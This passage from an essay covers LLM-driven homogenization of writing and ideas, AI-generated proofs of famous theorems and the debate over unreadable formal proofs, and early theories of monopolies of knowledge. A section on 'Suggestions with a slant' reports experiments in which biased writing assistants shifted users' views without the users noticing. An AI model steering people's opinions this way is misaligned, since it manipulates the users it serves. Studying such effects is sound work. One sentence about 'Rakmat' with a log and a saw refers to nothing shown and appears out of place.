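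*Linguistic Monoculture in LLM-Assisted Language Use* (Thejaswi, Kulshreshta and Oettershagen, 2026) describes a similar problem in writing style. In its mathematical model, a writer who adopts standard phrasing becomes easier to read, but everyone else loses the writer's distinctive voice. Because the writer does not bear that loss, they may conform more than is best for the group.

### Why the answers converge

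*The homogenizing effect of large language models on human expression and thought* (Sourati, Ziabari and Dehghani, 2026) argues that chatbots are making people's language, perspectives and reasoning more alike. It traces the problem first to training data. A language model learns to predict the next piece of text from a huge collection of writing, so the most common patterns influence it most. English speakers and rich countries supply far more of that writing than others do. When researchers asked GPT-3.5 questions from international surveys of values a thousand times, its answers varied much less than people's and were closest to those from rich Western democracies.

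Asking a model to answer as someone else does not reliably help. When one model was asked what a person with impaired vision thought about immigration, its answer began with a remark about not being able to see the US-Mexican border.

Companies then tune their models using people's ratings of the answers. If six raters in ten prefer a cheerful reply and four prefer a dry one, a model can earn the best average rating by being cheerful every time. Sourati and colleagues cite evidence that this kind of training reduces variety in style. The rules companies write for their models also apply to all users at once.

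Even a perfectly balanced model would bring people's answers closer together if they all relied on it. In *A Cognitive Framework for Idea Diversity in Large Language Models*, Deng, Brucks and Toubia (2026) give the example of a birdwatcher who, when asked to invent a fitness product, might propose a hiking app that follows migrating birds. People start from different places because each person knows a small and unusual part of what humans know. A model blends everyone's knowledge and starts from much the same place in every conversation, and hundreds of millions of people use the same few models.

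Finally, people adopt what they read. In Grimmett's *AI may be making us think and write more alike*, Sourati says that even people who don't use chatbots may feel pressure to speak like those around them, because the common way of speaking seems more credible. Their writing then becomes training data for later models, and Sourati and colleagues think this loop makes people converge further.

The model by Thejaswi and colleagues gives a reason to doubt that the retraining loop makes people write more alike by itself. Suppose one writer prefers "moreover" to "also" 10 percent of the time and another 50 percent of the time, while a chatbot uses it 60 percent of the time. If each writer settles halfway between their own preference and the chatbot's rate, they use it 35 and 55 percent of the time, which halves the gap between them from 40 points to 20. If the company keeps retraining the chatbot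 on what these two write, the chatbot drifts to their average preference of 30 percent, and they settle at 20 and 40. The gap is still 20 points, so retraining has changed how often they use "moreover" without making them any more alike.

### Build-a-Breeze Castle

In the best-known experiment on ideas, Doshi and Hauser (*Generative AI enhances individual creativity but reduces the collective diversity*, 2024) asked 293 people to write an eight-sentence story for teenagers and young adults. Some could ask GPT-4, a model from 2023, for one opening idea, some could ask for up to five, and the rest had no AI help. Another 600 people rated the stories without knowing who had had help. Access to five ideas raised scores for novelty by 8.1 percent and for usefulness by 9.0 percent, where usefulness meant roughly how suitable and publishable the story was. The least creative writers, judged by a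 separate test, gained most, and the most creative gained almost nothing.

Stories written with AI ideas were also more similar to one another. The increase was noticeable but not dramatic, at about a tenth of the range of similarity scores among the unaided stories.

Doshi and Hauser measured similarity with software that turns each text into a list of numbers and compares the lists. Deng and colleagues show that the resulting scores can reflect wording rather than ideas. Two people's advice to eat more fruit scored only 0.37 because they had phrased it differently. An AI's ideas for a smart kettlebell and a smart jump rope scored 0.71, largely because both descriptions mentioned sensors, tracking and an app. So some of the similarity Doshi and Hauser found between the stories may have come from their wording.

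Later tests are harder to explain this way. The Mack Institute's *New in Nature* describes a paper by Lennart Meincke, Gideon Nave and Christian Terwiesch, who analyzed five experiments in which people brainstormed with or without ChatGPT. In one, people invented a toy using a brick and a fan. Of the ideas from people using ChatGPT, 94 percent overlapped with others, and nine people independently called their toy "Build-a-Breeze Castle". The unaided ideas were all different. Across the five experiments, ChatGPT significantly reduced variety in 37 of 45 comparisons.

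Deng and colleagues asked 99 people for ten fitness product ideas each, and asked GPT-4o for ten in each of 99 separate conversations. They sorted every idea by the kind of fitness, the need it met and the form of the product, which allows 810 combinations. The people covered 208 and GPT-4o covered 89. The first ideas from ten conversations with GPT-5.6 Sol, a much newer model, covered about four categories on average, compared with nine for GPT-4o and fourteen for ten people. The experiment shows that the models' ideas were less varied than people's, but not what happens when people add their own thoughts to them.

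Merely seeing AI ideas can instead make people's ideas more varied. In *How AI Ideas Affect the Creativity, Diversity, and Evolution of Human Ideas* (2024), Ashkinaze, Mendelsohn and colleagues asked more than 800 volunteers to think of a creative use for an object such as a tire or a shoe. The volunteers first read a few example ideas, and their own answers could become examples for later volunteers. When many of the examples came from ChatGPT, the volunteers' ideas were more varied as a group but no more creative.

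This is probably because these volunteers had to invent something after reading the examples, while people in the toy experiment could submit what the chatbot gave them. Adding AI ideas to a pool of human ones may make the pool more varied, but replacing human ideas with AI ones makes it less varied.

### Favorite foods and festivals

For *AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances*, Agarwal, Naaman and Vashistha (2024) recruited 60 people in India and 58 in the United States. Each wrote in English about their favorite food, public figure and festival, then wrote an email asking a boss for two weeks off. About half saw suggestions from GPT-4o as they typed and could accept them with one key. GPT-4o's first suggestion was always pizza or sushi for the food and Christmas for the festival.

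The average similarity between an Indian and an American essay was 0.48 without AI and 0.54 with it, on a scale where 1 means identical. Agarwal and colleagues also trained a program to guess whether an Indian or an American had written an essay. It was right for 90.6 percent of unaided essays and 83.5 percent of those written with AI suggestions. Its accuracy on the emails, which rarely mention anything obviously Indian or American, fell from 82.9 percent to 60 percent, though there were only 53 unaided emails and 65 written with AI.

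One Indian participant, writing without AI, described worshipping the goddess Laxmi at Diwali and lighting the house with earthen lamps. Another, who had AI suggestions, also mentioned lamps and fireworks, but ended by describing a time "filled with happiness and warmth". Biryani was described without AI as cooked Malabar style with nutmeg and served with lemon pickle and date chutney, and with AI as having "rich flavors and spices".

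Indian participants used a narrower vocabulary than Americans when writing alone but an equally wide one with AI, so individual Indian essays became more varied in their words as the difference between the two groups disappeared. There is less evidence that the AI changed people's choices. Three of the 36 Indian participants with AI chose sushi, compared with none of the 24 without it, but the share who chose Christmas was nearly the same with and without AI. Participants accepted only about 12 percent of the suggestions they saw.

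The largest study of wording also separates wording from ideas most clearly. According to Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2026), a team led by Sourati analyzed more than 880,000 texts and had three language models rewrite thousands of them. Rewriting reduced variation in the complexity of the writing by 21 to 50 percent, but 87 percent of the new versions scored above 0.95 for similarity of meaning to the original. People who ask a chatbot to polish a draft may therefore sound more alike while still saying different things.

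Similar wording also has drawbacks. Programs that infer an author's traits from their writing were about six percentage points less accurate after the rewriting. That may protect people's privacy, but Sourati and colleagues point out that some signs of early Alzheimer's disease appear in language, such as leaving out small words like "the" and "are". A chatbot that tidies a patient's emails could hide these signs.

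### "Delve" on the radio and in the lecture hall

Some of the chatbots' vocabulary seems to have reached speech. *Empirical evidence of Large Language Model's influence on human spoken communication* (2024) describes an analysis of podcasts and of 360,445 academic talks on YouTube. To estimate ChatGPT's effect, the researchers compared "delve", a word it is known for overusing, with a "synthetic control", a combination of other words chosen to match the trend in "delve" before ChatGPT's release. After the release, "delve" and other words ChatGPT favors, such as "boast" and "swift", became more common in the talks.

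Unscripted speech is better evidence than a lecture that people have absorbed AI-associated words, because a lecturer may be reading a script that ChatGPT helped to write. *Model Misalignment and Language Change* (2025) tracked 34 such words in conversational podcasts before and after 2022 and compared them with synonyms, such as "explore" and "investigate" for "delve". It found traces of the AI-associated vocabulary in the podcasts, although most of the 34 words are formal and would not normally be common in conversation. But a comparison over time cannot show whether speakers picked up a word from a chatbot or from other people, and saying "delve" instead of "explore" changes very little about what a person thinks.

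### Suggestions with a slant

Writing assistants can also change opinions. Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023), in *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, asked 1,506 people to write a post on whether social media is good for society. Some had an assistant set up to argue one side. Their posts leaned toward that side, according to 500 independent judges, and so did their answers to a survey afterwards.

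*Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users' Attitudes on Societal Issues* reports two later experiments, with 2,582 people in all, that gave the same result for autocomplete suggestions. The topics included the death penalty and whether felons should be allowed to vote, according to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*. Scientific American reports that people tended not to notice the bias or the change in their own views, and that warning them made no difference.

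*Reactive Writers* (2026) offers an explanation. Writers in the study accepted only ideas they agreed with, but the assistant's suggestions determined which ideas they considered. Someone with mixed feelings about social media who is shown only its benefits can agree with every suggestion and still write a one-sided post. The researchers say their study was not strictly causal, so this explanation remains a hypothesis.

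People in the experiments answered the survey soon after writing, so the results do not show how long the change lasts. The researchers also slanted the assistants deliberately. A change in average opinion does not necessarily make people more alike. If three people rate a policy 1, 3 and 5 out of 5, and each moves a quarter of the way toward an assistant's position of 5, their ratings become 2, 3.5 and 5, which are closer together. If everyone instead moved up one point on a longer scale, they would disagree as much as before. Slanted assistants are a danger in either case, but they homogenize opinion only in the first.

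### Do chatbot users reason alike?

Making people reason alike would be a much more serious change than making them write alike, but there is far less evidence that language models do it. Sourati and colleagues describe research in which Menominee children, who are Native American, often grouped animals that share a habitat or depend on each other, while European-American children tended to group them by biological category. Rakmat, who kept the log with the saw, differed from people who had been to school in a similar way. Sourati and colleagues fear that chatbots will spread one approved style of reasoning, which is explicit and step-by-step.

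That style is not always best. In one test, GPT-4o had to learn to classify vehicles, most of which followed a simple rule while a few broke it. It took four times as long to learn the right labels when it reasoned step by step. Models also tend to give nearly the same idealized answer each time they estimate a quantity, whereas when many people estimate one, their errors partly cancel out and the average can be very accurate.

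These findings are about how models reason. Sourati and colleagues rely partly on the EEG study of essay writers for evidence of the effect on people, but that study has serious weaknesses and did not compare ways of reasoning. They acknowledge that nobody has tracked people's reasoning strategies over a long period of chatbot use.

A study could test the nature claim with problems that have several good solutions. One person works out 48 times 27 as 960 plus 336, and another as 1,350 minus 54. Researchers could record people's methods, let some of them use a chatbot for several months, and then test everyone without it. If the chatbot users as a group had come to use a smaller variety of methods than the others, the claim would gain some support, since their thinking would have changed in structure as well as in vocabulary.

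### Getting variety back

Much of the narrowing may come from how people use chatbots, and they can change that. Deng and colleagues had the model play a different character in each conversation, such as a retired politician who had campaigned for library funding. They also told it to list short titles first and revise them to be bolder and more distinct before writing out the ideas. With both changes, 83 conversations covered 240 combinations of fitness product, compared with 196 for 83 people. Similar instructions to revise did not make people's ideas more varied. In Knowledge at Wharton, Meincke and Terwiesch recommend varying the prompts, starting with human ideas and using several models.

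This works well for a company that needs a hundred ideas, because the company benefits from the variety. It helps the ten villagers less, because each of them needs one good idea and has no reason to check what the others asked. The invented characters are also a poor substitute for real differences of opinion. When the goal is to generate ideas, it doesn't matter whether a retired politician would want a particular exercise machine, but the character's accuracy matters a great deal if it stands in for retired politicians in a survey.

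People may also react against a style once they recognize it. Mingmeng Geng and Roberto Trotta reported in 2025 that "delve" became less common in scientific abstracts soon after people began pointing to it as a sign of ChatGPT, while less conspicuous words such as "significant" kept spreading. In Thejaswi and colleagues' model, writers who still give some weight to their own preferences never become identical, and chatbots that adapt to each user can preserve differences. But people can resist only the influence they notice, and those who wrote with slanted assistants mostly did not notice it.

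Others reply that schools and printed books standardized language long ago, and that this did much good. Sourati and colleagues agree that a shared standard makes communication easier and that some variety does more harm than good. But they argue that a pupil has to absorb what a book or teacher offers and adapt it to what they already know, whereas a chatbot can supply the finished reasoning. This argument fits someone who copies a chatbot's answer better than someone who argues with it. In the experiment by Agarwal and colleagues, however, Indian participants' essays became more like the Americans' even though the participants changed or deleted at least one suggestion they had accepted in about 63 percent of their writing tasks.

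## Mathematics after AI learned to prove theorems

A chatbot can write a good essay for someone who has barely thought about the subject. Until 2026 research mathematics seemed safer from this, because anyone who produced a hard new proof had almost certainly understood it. AI systems have since proved theorems that mathematicians had failed to prove for decades, and nobody yet understands the proof of the most famous one. Mathematicians are now arguing about what they wanted proofs for.

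### From lemmas to the Riemann hypothesis

In February 2026 eleven mathematicians published First Proof, a set of ten research questions, to find out what AI could solve without an expert's help. In *The fall of the theorem economy*, Bessis compares the questions to lemmas, the smaller results that mathematicians prove on the way to a theorem. The mathematician Daniel Litt estimated that the AI teams had together solved six to eight of the ten. The teams also produced many wrong answers, and OpenAI could not tell which of its own answers were right.

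A second round had stricter rules. Tao (2026) reports in *Mathematics in the Age of AI* that experts refereed solutions from four AI systems, built on models publicly available in late May. On seven of the ten problems, at least one system's solution passed, at a cost of tens to hundreds of dollars per problem.

Better-known problems soon followed. In May OpenAI announced that a language model had resolved a conjecture by Paul Erdős about how many pairs in a set of points can be exactly one unit apart. On 8 September the company published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, one of seven for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offers a million dollars each. The problem is whether the equations of fluid flow can break down, and OpenAI's proof showed that they can when a smooth outside force acts on the fluid. Levent Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster had been working on a rival proof, and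 a dispute over credit began at once. On 6 October OpenAI released hundreds of results, most of them produced from a single prompt.

The Riemann hypothesis, which dates from 1859, was the most famous open problem in mathematics. It helps to explain how the prime numbers, such as 2, 3, 5 and 7, are spread among the other whole numbers. A standard formula predicts about 78,628 primes below one million, and the actual number is 78,498, which is 130 fewer. The hypothesis is a claim about where the related Riemann zeta function equals zero, and those points determine how large the formula's errors can get. In 1976 Lowell Schoenfeld showed that, if the hypothesis is true, the error at one million cannot exceed 550, and he gave a similar limit for larger numbers.

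Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, recalls that the UCLA mathematician Terence Tao had recently speculated that an AI-assisted proof might come in 2050. The proof came on 20 November 2026, after Alpöge, who works for Anthropic, had worked on it for months with the company's model Claude. On the same day, he and Buckmaster released a proof that the Navier–Stokes equations can break down even without an outside force.

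### A proof that a program can check

Alpöge released the proof in Lean, a programming language for mathematics, instead of publishing an ordinary paper. *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026) defines a formal proof as one that has been checked exhaustively against the foundations of mathematics and the basic rules of logic. A computer usually does the checking because there are too many steps for a person.

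To prove that the sum of two even numbers is even, a person might call the numbers 2m and 2n and point out that 2m + 2n = 2(m + n). In a formal proof, the author must also define "even" and justify taking out the 2 by a rule allowed in the system. The program then checks each step against the rules, without using any information about why the author chose to write the numbers that way.

To understand a proof, a reader has to see its plan as well as check its steps. Seeing the plan means knowing which few steps the argument mainly depends on and why anyone would expect them to work. In the proof about even numbers, the plan is obvious. Alpöge's proof has 17 million lines, which Williams thinks is probably more Lean code than people have ever written. Romero (2026) reports in *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything* that Alpöge's attempt at a version in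 ordinary prose passed 250,000 pages, and that Alpöge called it an "unreadable travesty of slop". Reading it at 50 pages a day would take nearly 14 years.

Lean checks a proof only against the statement the author typed in, which may not be the theorem people have in mind. The mathematician Kevin Buzzard gives an example in Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026). Fermat's Last Theorem says that no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is 3 or more. Written in Lean for all "natural numbers", the statement is false, because Lean counts 0 as a natural number and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Lean would reject any proof of that version. But a slip could also make a hard statement easy to prove, and then Lean would accept a proof of something nobody cared about.

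The proof of the Riemann hypothesis has passed tests for this and for other possible errors. Mathlib, the main library of mathematics written in Lean, already contained a statement of the hypothesis that experts had vetted. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), published a day after the proof, reports that dozens of people had compiled the code. Two independent tools confirmed that it proves exactly Mathlib's statement, and several checking programs, written by different people in different languages, accepted the proof. The hypothesis is therefore true. The communities said they looked forward to others explaining the new ideas in the proof.

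Buzzard counts 290 results in OpenAI's October release that came with Lean code. In about 38 of them, the code does not state the paper's main theorem. OpenAI never said that it did, but a reader who saw only that a paper "came with Lean code" could easily assume so. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) describes a similar finding by Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen about OpenAI's Navier–Stokes result. The formal proof does not correspond to the written one, so checking the formal proof does not show whether the written proof is sound.

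### Correct but unreadable

*After Math* (De Toffoli and Duede, 2026) distinguishes a logical proof, which a mechanical procedure can check, from an intelligible one, which gives mathematicians ideas they can grasp, share and use again. Alpöge's proof is logical but not intelligible. Proofs used to be both, because nobody could build an enormously complicated logical proof without first having some of the ideas that made the theorem true, but AI can now produce logical proofs that are not intelligible.

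A proof can also be intelligible and wrong. Hours after Alpöge announced a proof that mathematicians could trust but not follow, the Stanford mathematician Ravi Vakil posted a 940-page draft proof of the same hypothesis, which Alessandro Masullo had written without AI. This one could be followed, but Torres reports that within about eight hours several readers had used AI models to find problems in it, so mathematicians could not trust it.

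De Toffoli and Duede conclude that OpenAI gave mathematicians an answer to the Navier–Stokes problem but not a solution. This is partly a dispute about the word "solution". OpenAI proved that the equations can break down, and further explanation will not make that more certain. But the Clay Institute's own page supports De Toffoli and Duede's claim that mathematicians expected more from the problem, since it says that a proof gives "not only certitude, but also understanding".

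The gap existed before modern AI. In 1976 Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken used a computer to show that four colors are enough for any map, and mathematicians argued over whether a proof with so many cases counted. Hales's own proof of the Kepler conjecture, about the densest way to stack spheres, was so hard to check that he led a project to formalize it. But Appel, Haken and Hales knew the plan of their proofs and had designed the calculations that the machines carried out, whereas with the Riemann hypothesis even the plan has to be worked out afterwards.

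In *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, Tao (2026) ranked the results of 20 November by how well people had "digested" them. The best digested was a proof about the Euler equations, an older model of fluid flow, which AI had helped to produce but people could read. Next was the new Navier–Stokes proof, which had a clear strategy but still needed a proper write-up. The Riemann proof was the least digested. An early look suggested that it used some of the most advanced number theory of recent decades, and Tao expected digestion to take some time, though he thought having a human author to ask would help.

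### When solving problems stood for everything else

Tao had considered this situation in July, before OpenAI's autumn results, in a lecture to the International Congress of Mathematicians. In *Mathematics in the Age of AI*, which is based on that lecture, he put aside the usual argument about what AI could do and asked readers to suppose that it would soon manage a reasonable share of research-level tasks. He then asked what mathematicians wanted to achieve by doing research.

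Tao compared the question to the crisis in the foundations of mathematics early in the twentieth century. Paradoxes forced mathematicians to state rules of reasoning they had taken for granted, and those rules now allow computers to check proofs. He expects a similar benefit from stating the goals of research, which mathematicians have mostly left to historians and philosophers.

His list includes solving problems, building theories, understanding the world, sustaining a community, training the next generation, adding to shared knowledge and creating work of lasting beauty. These goals used to advance together. A mathematician who solved a hard problem often had to invent a technique. Others took up the technique, taught it to students, put it in textbooks and found uses for it elsewhere. Universities and prize committees could therefore treat solving problems as a proxy for the other goals,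 which are harder to see, and by rewarding it they advanced most of the others as well.

Proxies are vulnerable to Goodhart's law. In the version Tao takes from the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern, a measure stops being useful once people aim for it directly. Suppose a department hires whoever has proved the most theorems, because theorems are a sign of understanding. If applicants can get theorems from an AI, the department can no longer use the count to judge who understands the subject.

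Tao gives two reasons AI is especially likely to cause this. Generative models are built to produce output that looks right, which makes them good at finding gaps between a measure and the thing it measures. The AI industry also has a financial interest in achievements it can count and advertise, and solved problems are ideal for that.

Tao then tests the goal of solving problems, revising it each time he finds a flaw. The simplest version is to solve as many problems as possible. This fails even without AI, because mathematicians with public email addresses already receive a steady supply of false proofs of the Riemann hypothesis. So he adds that somebody must verify the solutions.

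Verified solutions can still be incomprehensible. A website that collects Erdős's problems already had dozens of AI-generated proofs, many of which no expert had volunteered to vouch for. Some submitters said they were not qualified to check the proofs. Tao therefore adds a third stage, in which authors explain the proof clearly.

A proof can also be written too smoothly. When people write a proof, the hard parts usually leave traces, such as an unusually careful lemma or an apologetic remark, so readers know where to slow down. AI can polish a proof until the routine and difficult steps look equally easy. Tao's example is a page from a 1991 paper by Jean Bourgain, covered in frustrated notes that Tao made when he was young. By struggling with such papers he learned how Bourgain thought, and later he looked forward to reading them.

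The fourth stage is acceptance, when other mathematicians digest the result and use it in their own work. Authors can help by describing their insights and false starts, but others still have to digest the result themselves. In the last stage, the result enters the definitive theory of its subject. Mathematicians restate it in its natural generality, replace its first proof with the right one, connect it to related results and teach it to students. This stage is the slowest, and Tao considers it the most valuable. He notes that AI systems also depend on it, since they learned mathematics from theories that people had already refined.

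Tao expands the goal of solving problems into five stages: solving, verifying, communicating, digesting and incorporating the result into the theory. He says mathematicians had only ever stated the first as a goal. AI speeds up the early stages much more than the later ones, so he expects proofs to pile up before they reach the later ones. Journals, prizes and hiring rules developed when proofs were scarce, and may work badly when there are too many.

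Tao's rule, which follows from the chain, is that authors should not publish a result unless they can give a clear, expert-level talk on it, with correct attribution. He would treat a proof that no human can explain as incomplete, "even if it has been formally verified". The idea goes back to the American mathematician William Thurston, whose essay *On Proof and Progress in Mathematics* (1994) Tao quotes. Thurston measured mathematicians' success by whether their work helped people to "understand and think more clearly and effectively about math", and denied that they were trying to meet "some abstract production quota" of theorems.

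If we apply the rule to November's events, the Riemann hypothesis is proved, but its proof is incomplete until someone can explain it. This sounds odd, but the two statements are compatible if "incomplete" describes the proof's contribution to human mathematics and not the certainty of the theorem. The rule is then a claim about what is valuable, and no further checking by computers could refute it.

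The argument's premise that the goals used to move together can be tested against evidence. Tao supports it with a typical story of how a solved problem leads to new techniques, rather than with a study. The premise has exceptions, such as the four-color theorem, but it only needs to be mostly true, because an imperfect proxy can still be useful.

Much also depends on whether the later stages stay slow. Tao expects AI to get better at exposition, and his argument allows for it to help people digest proofs too. Digestion, as he uses the word, has to happen in people, so a better AI tutor might shorten that stage considerably without removing the need for it.

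### The theorem economy

In April 2026, David Bessis, who left academic mathematics to found a machine-learning company, had described how the same proxy affects mathematicians' careers. In what he calls the theorem economy, mathematicians create value by inventing concepts but are rewarded for proving theorems. He says sarcastically that definitions earn nothing, explaining other people's work counts against you, and the best jobs go to those who proved the hardest theorems. The British mathematician G. H. Hardy expressed this attitude harshly when he called exposition "work for second-rate minds".

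Bessis gives himself as an example. He is best known for settling a conjecture about certain groups of symmetries, but says the real innovation was in two definitions that made the proof possible. He published those in a preprint that he never submitted to a journal. Giving the credit to the proof was fair enough while the same person found the ideas and proved the theorem, because a solved conjecture was good evidence that the solver had found a new idea, but with AI it no longer is.

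Bessis also described a "nuclear scenario" in which an AI company spends billions of dollars and produces a two-million-line Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis within a year. He did not expect exactly that to happen. Seven months later, Alpöge released a proof more than eight times as long.

A smaller case shows how the rewards can work against understanding. Maryna Viazovska won a Fields Medal for work on the best way to pack spheres in 8 and 24 dimensions. Volunteers from the Mathlib community were spending years turning her proofs into clear, reusable Lean code. In early 2026 a company called Math Inc. used AI to finish the formalization in about 200,000 lines that people could not easily read or build on. The company got the credit for being first, which left the volunteers little to gain from tidying up the code. Patrick Massot, a Mathlib expert, predicted that AI companies would turn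 the area into a "giant radioactive wasteland".

Jeremy Avigad, who saw the dispute up close, wrote in March that AI would soon prove theorems better than people, and that mathematicians should take charge of the technology instead of fighting it. In October, Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues (2026) responded to enthusiasts who wanted to put the whole subject into Lean as quickly as possible. *How to Formalize All of Mathematics* argued that a coordinated effort could greatly expand mathematical discovery, but a careless one would probably do lasting damage.

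Five days before OpenAI's announcement in September, Tao (2026) wrote on Mastodon that he feared a mostly AI-generated solution to the Navier–Stokes problem could harm a whole field by spoiling the problem as a source of further advances. Engineers already simulate fluids well, so settling the problem would not transform weather forecasting. It mattered because working on it was likely to lead to new mathematics.

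It is too early to know whether that has happened with the Riemann hypothesis. In March Tao said that mathematicians prize such problems partly because solving them seems to require a new kind of mathematics, or a new link between distant areas. If Alpöge's proof contains either, somebody may find it later, and understanding will only have been delayed. Williams reports that the proof is too long and rough to tell yet. The evidence so far shows that AI can separate a proof from the thinking once needed to produce it, which Tao and Tanya Klowden call decoupling, but not that the separation is permanent.

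### What the Leiden Declaration defends

Mathematicians had begun to organize a response before the largest results appeared. In September 2025 about sixty mathematicians, computer scientists, philosophers, historians and social scientists met at Leiden University. Sixteen of them then spent eight months on a statement of principles, with comments from many other mathematicians. Alper, Barany and colleagues (2026) published it on 2 June as the *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics*. The International Mathematical Union, which runs the congress where Tao spoke, endorsed it, and more than 2,600 people had signed it at an early count.

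The drafters based their recommendations on five values. Proofs should give certainty and explain why a result is true. Results should have authors who take credit and responsibility for them. Anyone should in principle be able to follow and verify an argument without secret knowledge or privately owned equipment. Mathematicians should judge work by shared standards of depth, difficulty and significance. Research should build understanding and judgment among mathematicians who choose their own questions.

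The last value leads to the declaration's claim about autonomy. The declaration warns that, as technology companies do more mathematics, researchers may come to choose questions because AI can handle them and not because experts think they matter. It says companies are interested because a computer can check a formal proof without human help, so they can generate huge numbers of problems and use the results to train models for other purposes. Universities are short of money, and mathematicians who work with these companies often do so on unequal terms. The declaration therefore asks for public research laboratories that are independent of industry.

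Alpöge's proof gives this concern some substance. He produced it with an internal model that outsiders cannot use, although they can check the result. According to Torres, he wrote that the timing of his announcement was "subject to a constraint to respect", which he had discussed with Anthropic's leadership. This means that a company had some say in when the world learned of the most famous result in the subject, though it doesn't show that the company chose the problem or influenced the mathematics.

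Checking a proof can also depend on a company's help. When Anthropic asked Buzzard to look at its 13-million-line proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, his computer ran out of memory, and he could compile the code only after the company lent him a much larger machine. By contrast, dozens of people compiled the proof of the Riemann hypothesis within a day.

David Bachman, an American professor of mathematics, agrees with most of the declaration's values, but argues in *The Leiden Declaration* that the declaration's recommendations protect the culture of mathematics more than those values. His main example is credit. Mathematicians cite the results they use directly, but not the results on which those depend. As AI adds more layers of proof, more human work will lie below the layer that gets cited, and even a company with the best intentions could not prevent this. Bachman would also let AI learn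 from published proofs, because he thinks proven truths belong to humanity. If that speeds up discovery, some loss of individual credit may be worth accepting.

This criticism works well against the declaration's rules on attribution. Academic credit is largely a way of rewarding people, and mathematicians could replace it with another without giving up anything they value for its own sake. The criticism works less well against the demand for understanding, because understanding is a reason for doing mathematics in the first place. Bachman also complains that the declaration says little about what to do with verified proofs that nobody can comprehend. As a partial answer, it suggests that mathematical organizations and research funders might require people to describe the central arguments of results obtained by automated tools. Under such a rule, a proof whose shortest version runs to ten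 billion lines, which is Bachman's example, might never be published.

### Is the truth enough?

Some mathematicians care more about whether a theorem is right than about who understands it. Hales, who had spent years making one difficult proof certain, says that what matters to him is the consistency of mathematics and its "unparalleled reliability in support of science and civilization". A bridge or a cipher that relies on a theorem does not become safer when more people understand the theorem.

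The Riemann hypothesis is this side's best example. Hundreds of papers and books work out what follows if it is true. When it was proved in November, all those conclusions became theorems, including Schoenfeld's bound on the error in estimating the number of primes up to a given size. Mathematicians can now use them without assuming the hypothesis, regardless of who found the proof or whether anyone can explain it.

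So a verified proof is worth having by itself, even if we call it "incomplete." But nearly every expert already believed the hypothesis, so little of what the proof established about the primes surprised them. They had hoped to learn why the hypothesis was true, and confirming that it was true did not explain this.

The disagreement is therefore more about how much delay understanding is worth than about whether truth matters. The declaration asks mathematicians to consider whether protecting its values "may be worth a delay in obtaining results". Many people would reject such a delay when the safety of a drug or a reactor is at stake. Similarly, Bessis thinks it would be rational to spend ten billion dollars on computing for the equations of a fusion reactor even if understanding had to wait a century, but he would not say the same of the Riemann hypothesis.

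### Paying people to explain

If understanding is the goal, universities could reward the people who produce it. Tao wants mathematicians to give less weight to being first and more to explaining, refereeing and reworking results. Hiring committees would find explanations harder to assess than proofs. They can establish that a conjecture was open and that a candidate's proof is correct, but if a candidate wrote the account that made someone else's proof usable, they have to judge how much better other people now understand it.

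Bessis criticizes counting theorems but admits that it made decisions less arbitrary and helped protect mathematics from complacency and nepotism. A committee that rewarded clarity instead would have to rely on its own taste or that of the candidate's friends.

Exposition could develop the problem that theorems already have. AI can already write fluent mathematics, and Tao expects it to improve, so a well-written survey may soon be weak evidence that its author understands the subject. Tao's test, a live talk, is harder to pass by copying because the audience can interrupt and ask what a step means. Socrates preferred conversation to writing for the same reason. But departments with hundreds of applicants don't have time to hear a talk from each one.

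Bessis notes that supervisors usually give doctoral students problems they expect to be within reach, partly so that the students learn by solving them. Those are among the problems AI can now solve most easily. Pupils with a calculator still had to decide what to calculate, but a student who gives a whole research problem to an AI may skip the work that was meant to train them. Tao would restrict AI quite tightly in education, since nobody becomes a mathematician by handing in correct homework. So far, the results of 2026 have mainly shown what AI systems can prove, not how mathematicians' own abilities are changing.

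Some young mathematicians also doubt that the profession will have room for them, though the evidence is anecdotal. Bessis writes that many are joining AI companies and that academics without permanent jobs are showing signs of despair. He quotes Ashvin Swaminathan, a postdoctoral fellow at Harvard, who wondered how long research mathematics would last as a profession "outside of the most elite institutions". Swaminathan did not expect teaching to fund research, because far fewer students were asking for tutoring or coming to office hours, and many did very well on homework but much worse on exams. Bessis published these remarks in April, seven months before the proof of the Riemann hypothesis.

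## Who decides which kinds of thinking count

Mathematicians can argue among themselves about what to reward, because they referee one another's papers and sit on one another's hiring committees. Most people have less say. A pupil takes an exam that someone else wrote, and a job applicant learns from the advertisement what the employer wants. Several scholars have tried to explain how a group gains the power to set such standards, and what part its tools play.

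### Scribes and empires

In the late 1940s the Canadian economic historian Harold Innis, who influenced McLuhan, began to argue that ruling groups keep power partly by controlling the means of communication. He called the result a monopoly of knowledge. The Daily Omnivore's *Monopolies of Knowledge* (2012) gives the example of ancient Egypt, where writing took so long to learn that only priests and scribes mastered it. Innis thought such monopolies gradually suppress new ways of thinking and leave their holders out of touch with society.

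Innis expected challenges to a monopoly of knowledge to come from people on the margins who take up a medium of their own. According to media-studies.ca, one of his cases was the medieval Church, whose Latin writing on parchment lost ground to writing in everyday languages on paper. But new media soon come under someone's control too, as printing did in London under the Stationers' Company, and Innis knew this. *The Bias of Communication*, an encyclopedia article on his theories, quotes his complaint that newspapers and magazines had created "vast monopolies of communication". The theory is hard to test, since a historian can nearly always find a monopoly behind an old medium and a rival medium behind its decline.

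The French anthropologist Claude Lévi-Strauss made a harsher claim in "A Writing Lesson", a chapter of *Tristes Tropiques* (1955). In 1938 he handed out paper and pencils among the Nambikwara of Brazil, who had no writing, and most of them drew wavy lines. Their chief took a sheet of scribbles from a basket in front of his people and spent two hours pretending to read out a list of the gifts Lévi-Strauss owed them. Lévi-Strauss concluded that the chief understood how writing gives a man authority but not how it records anything.

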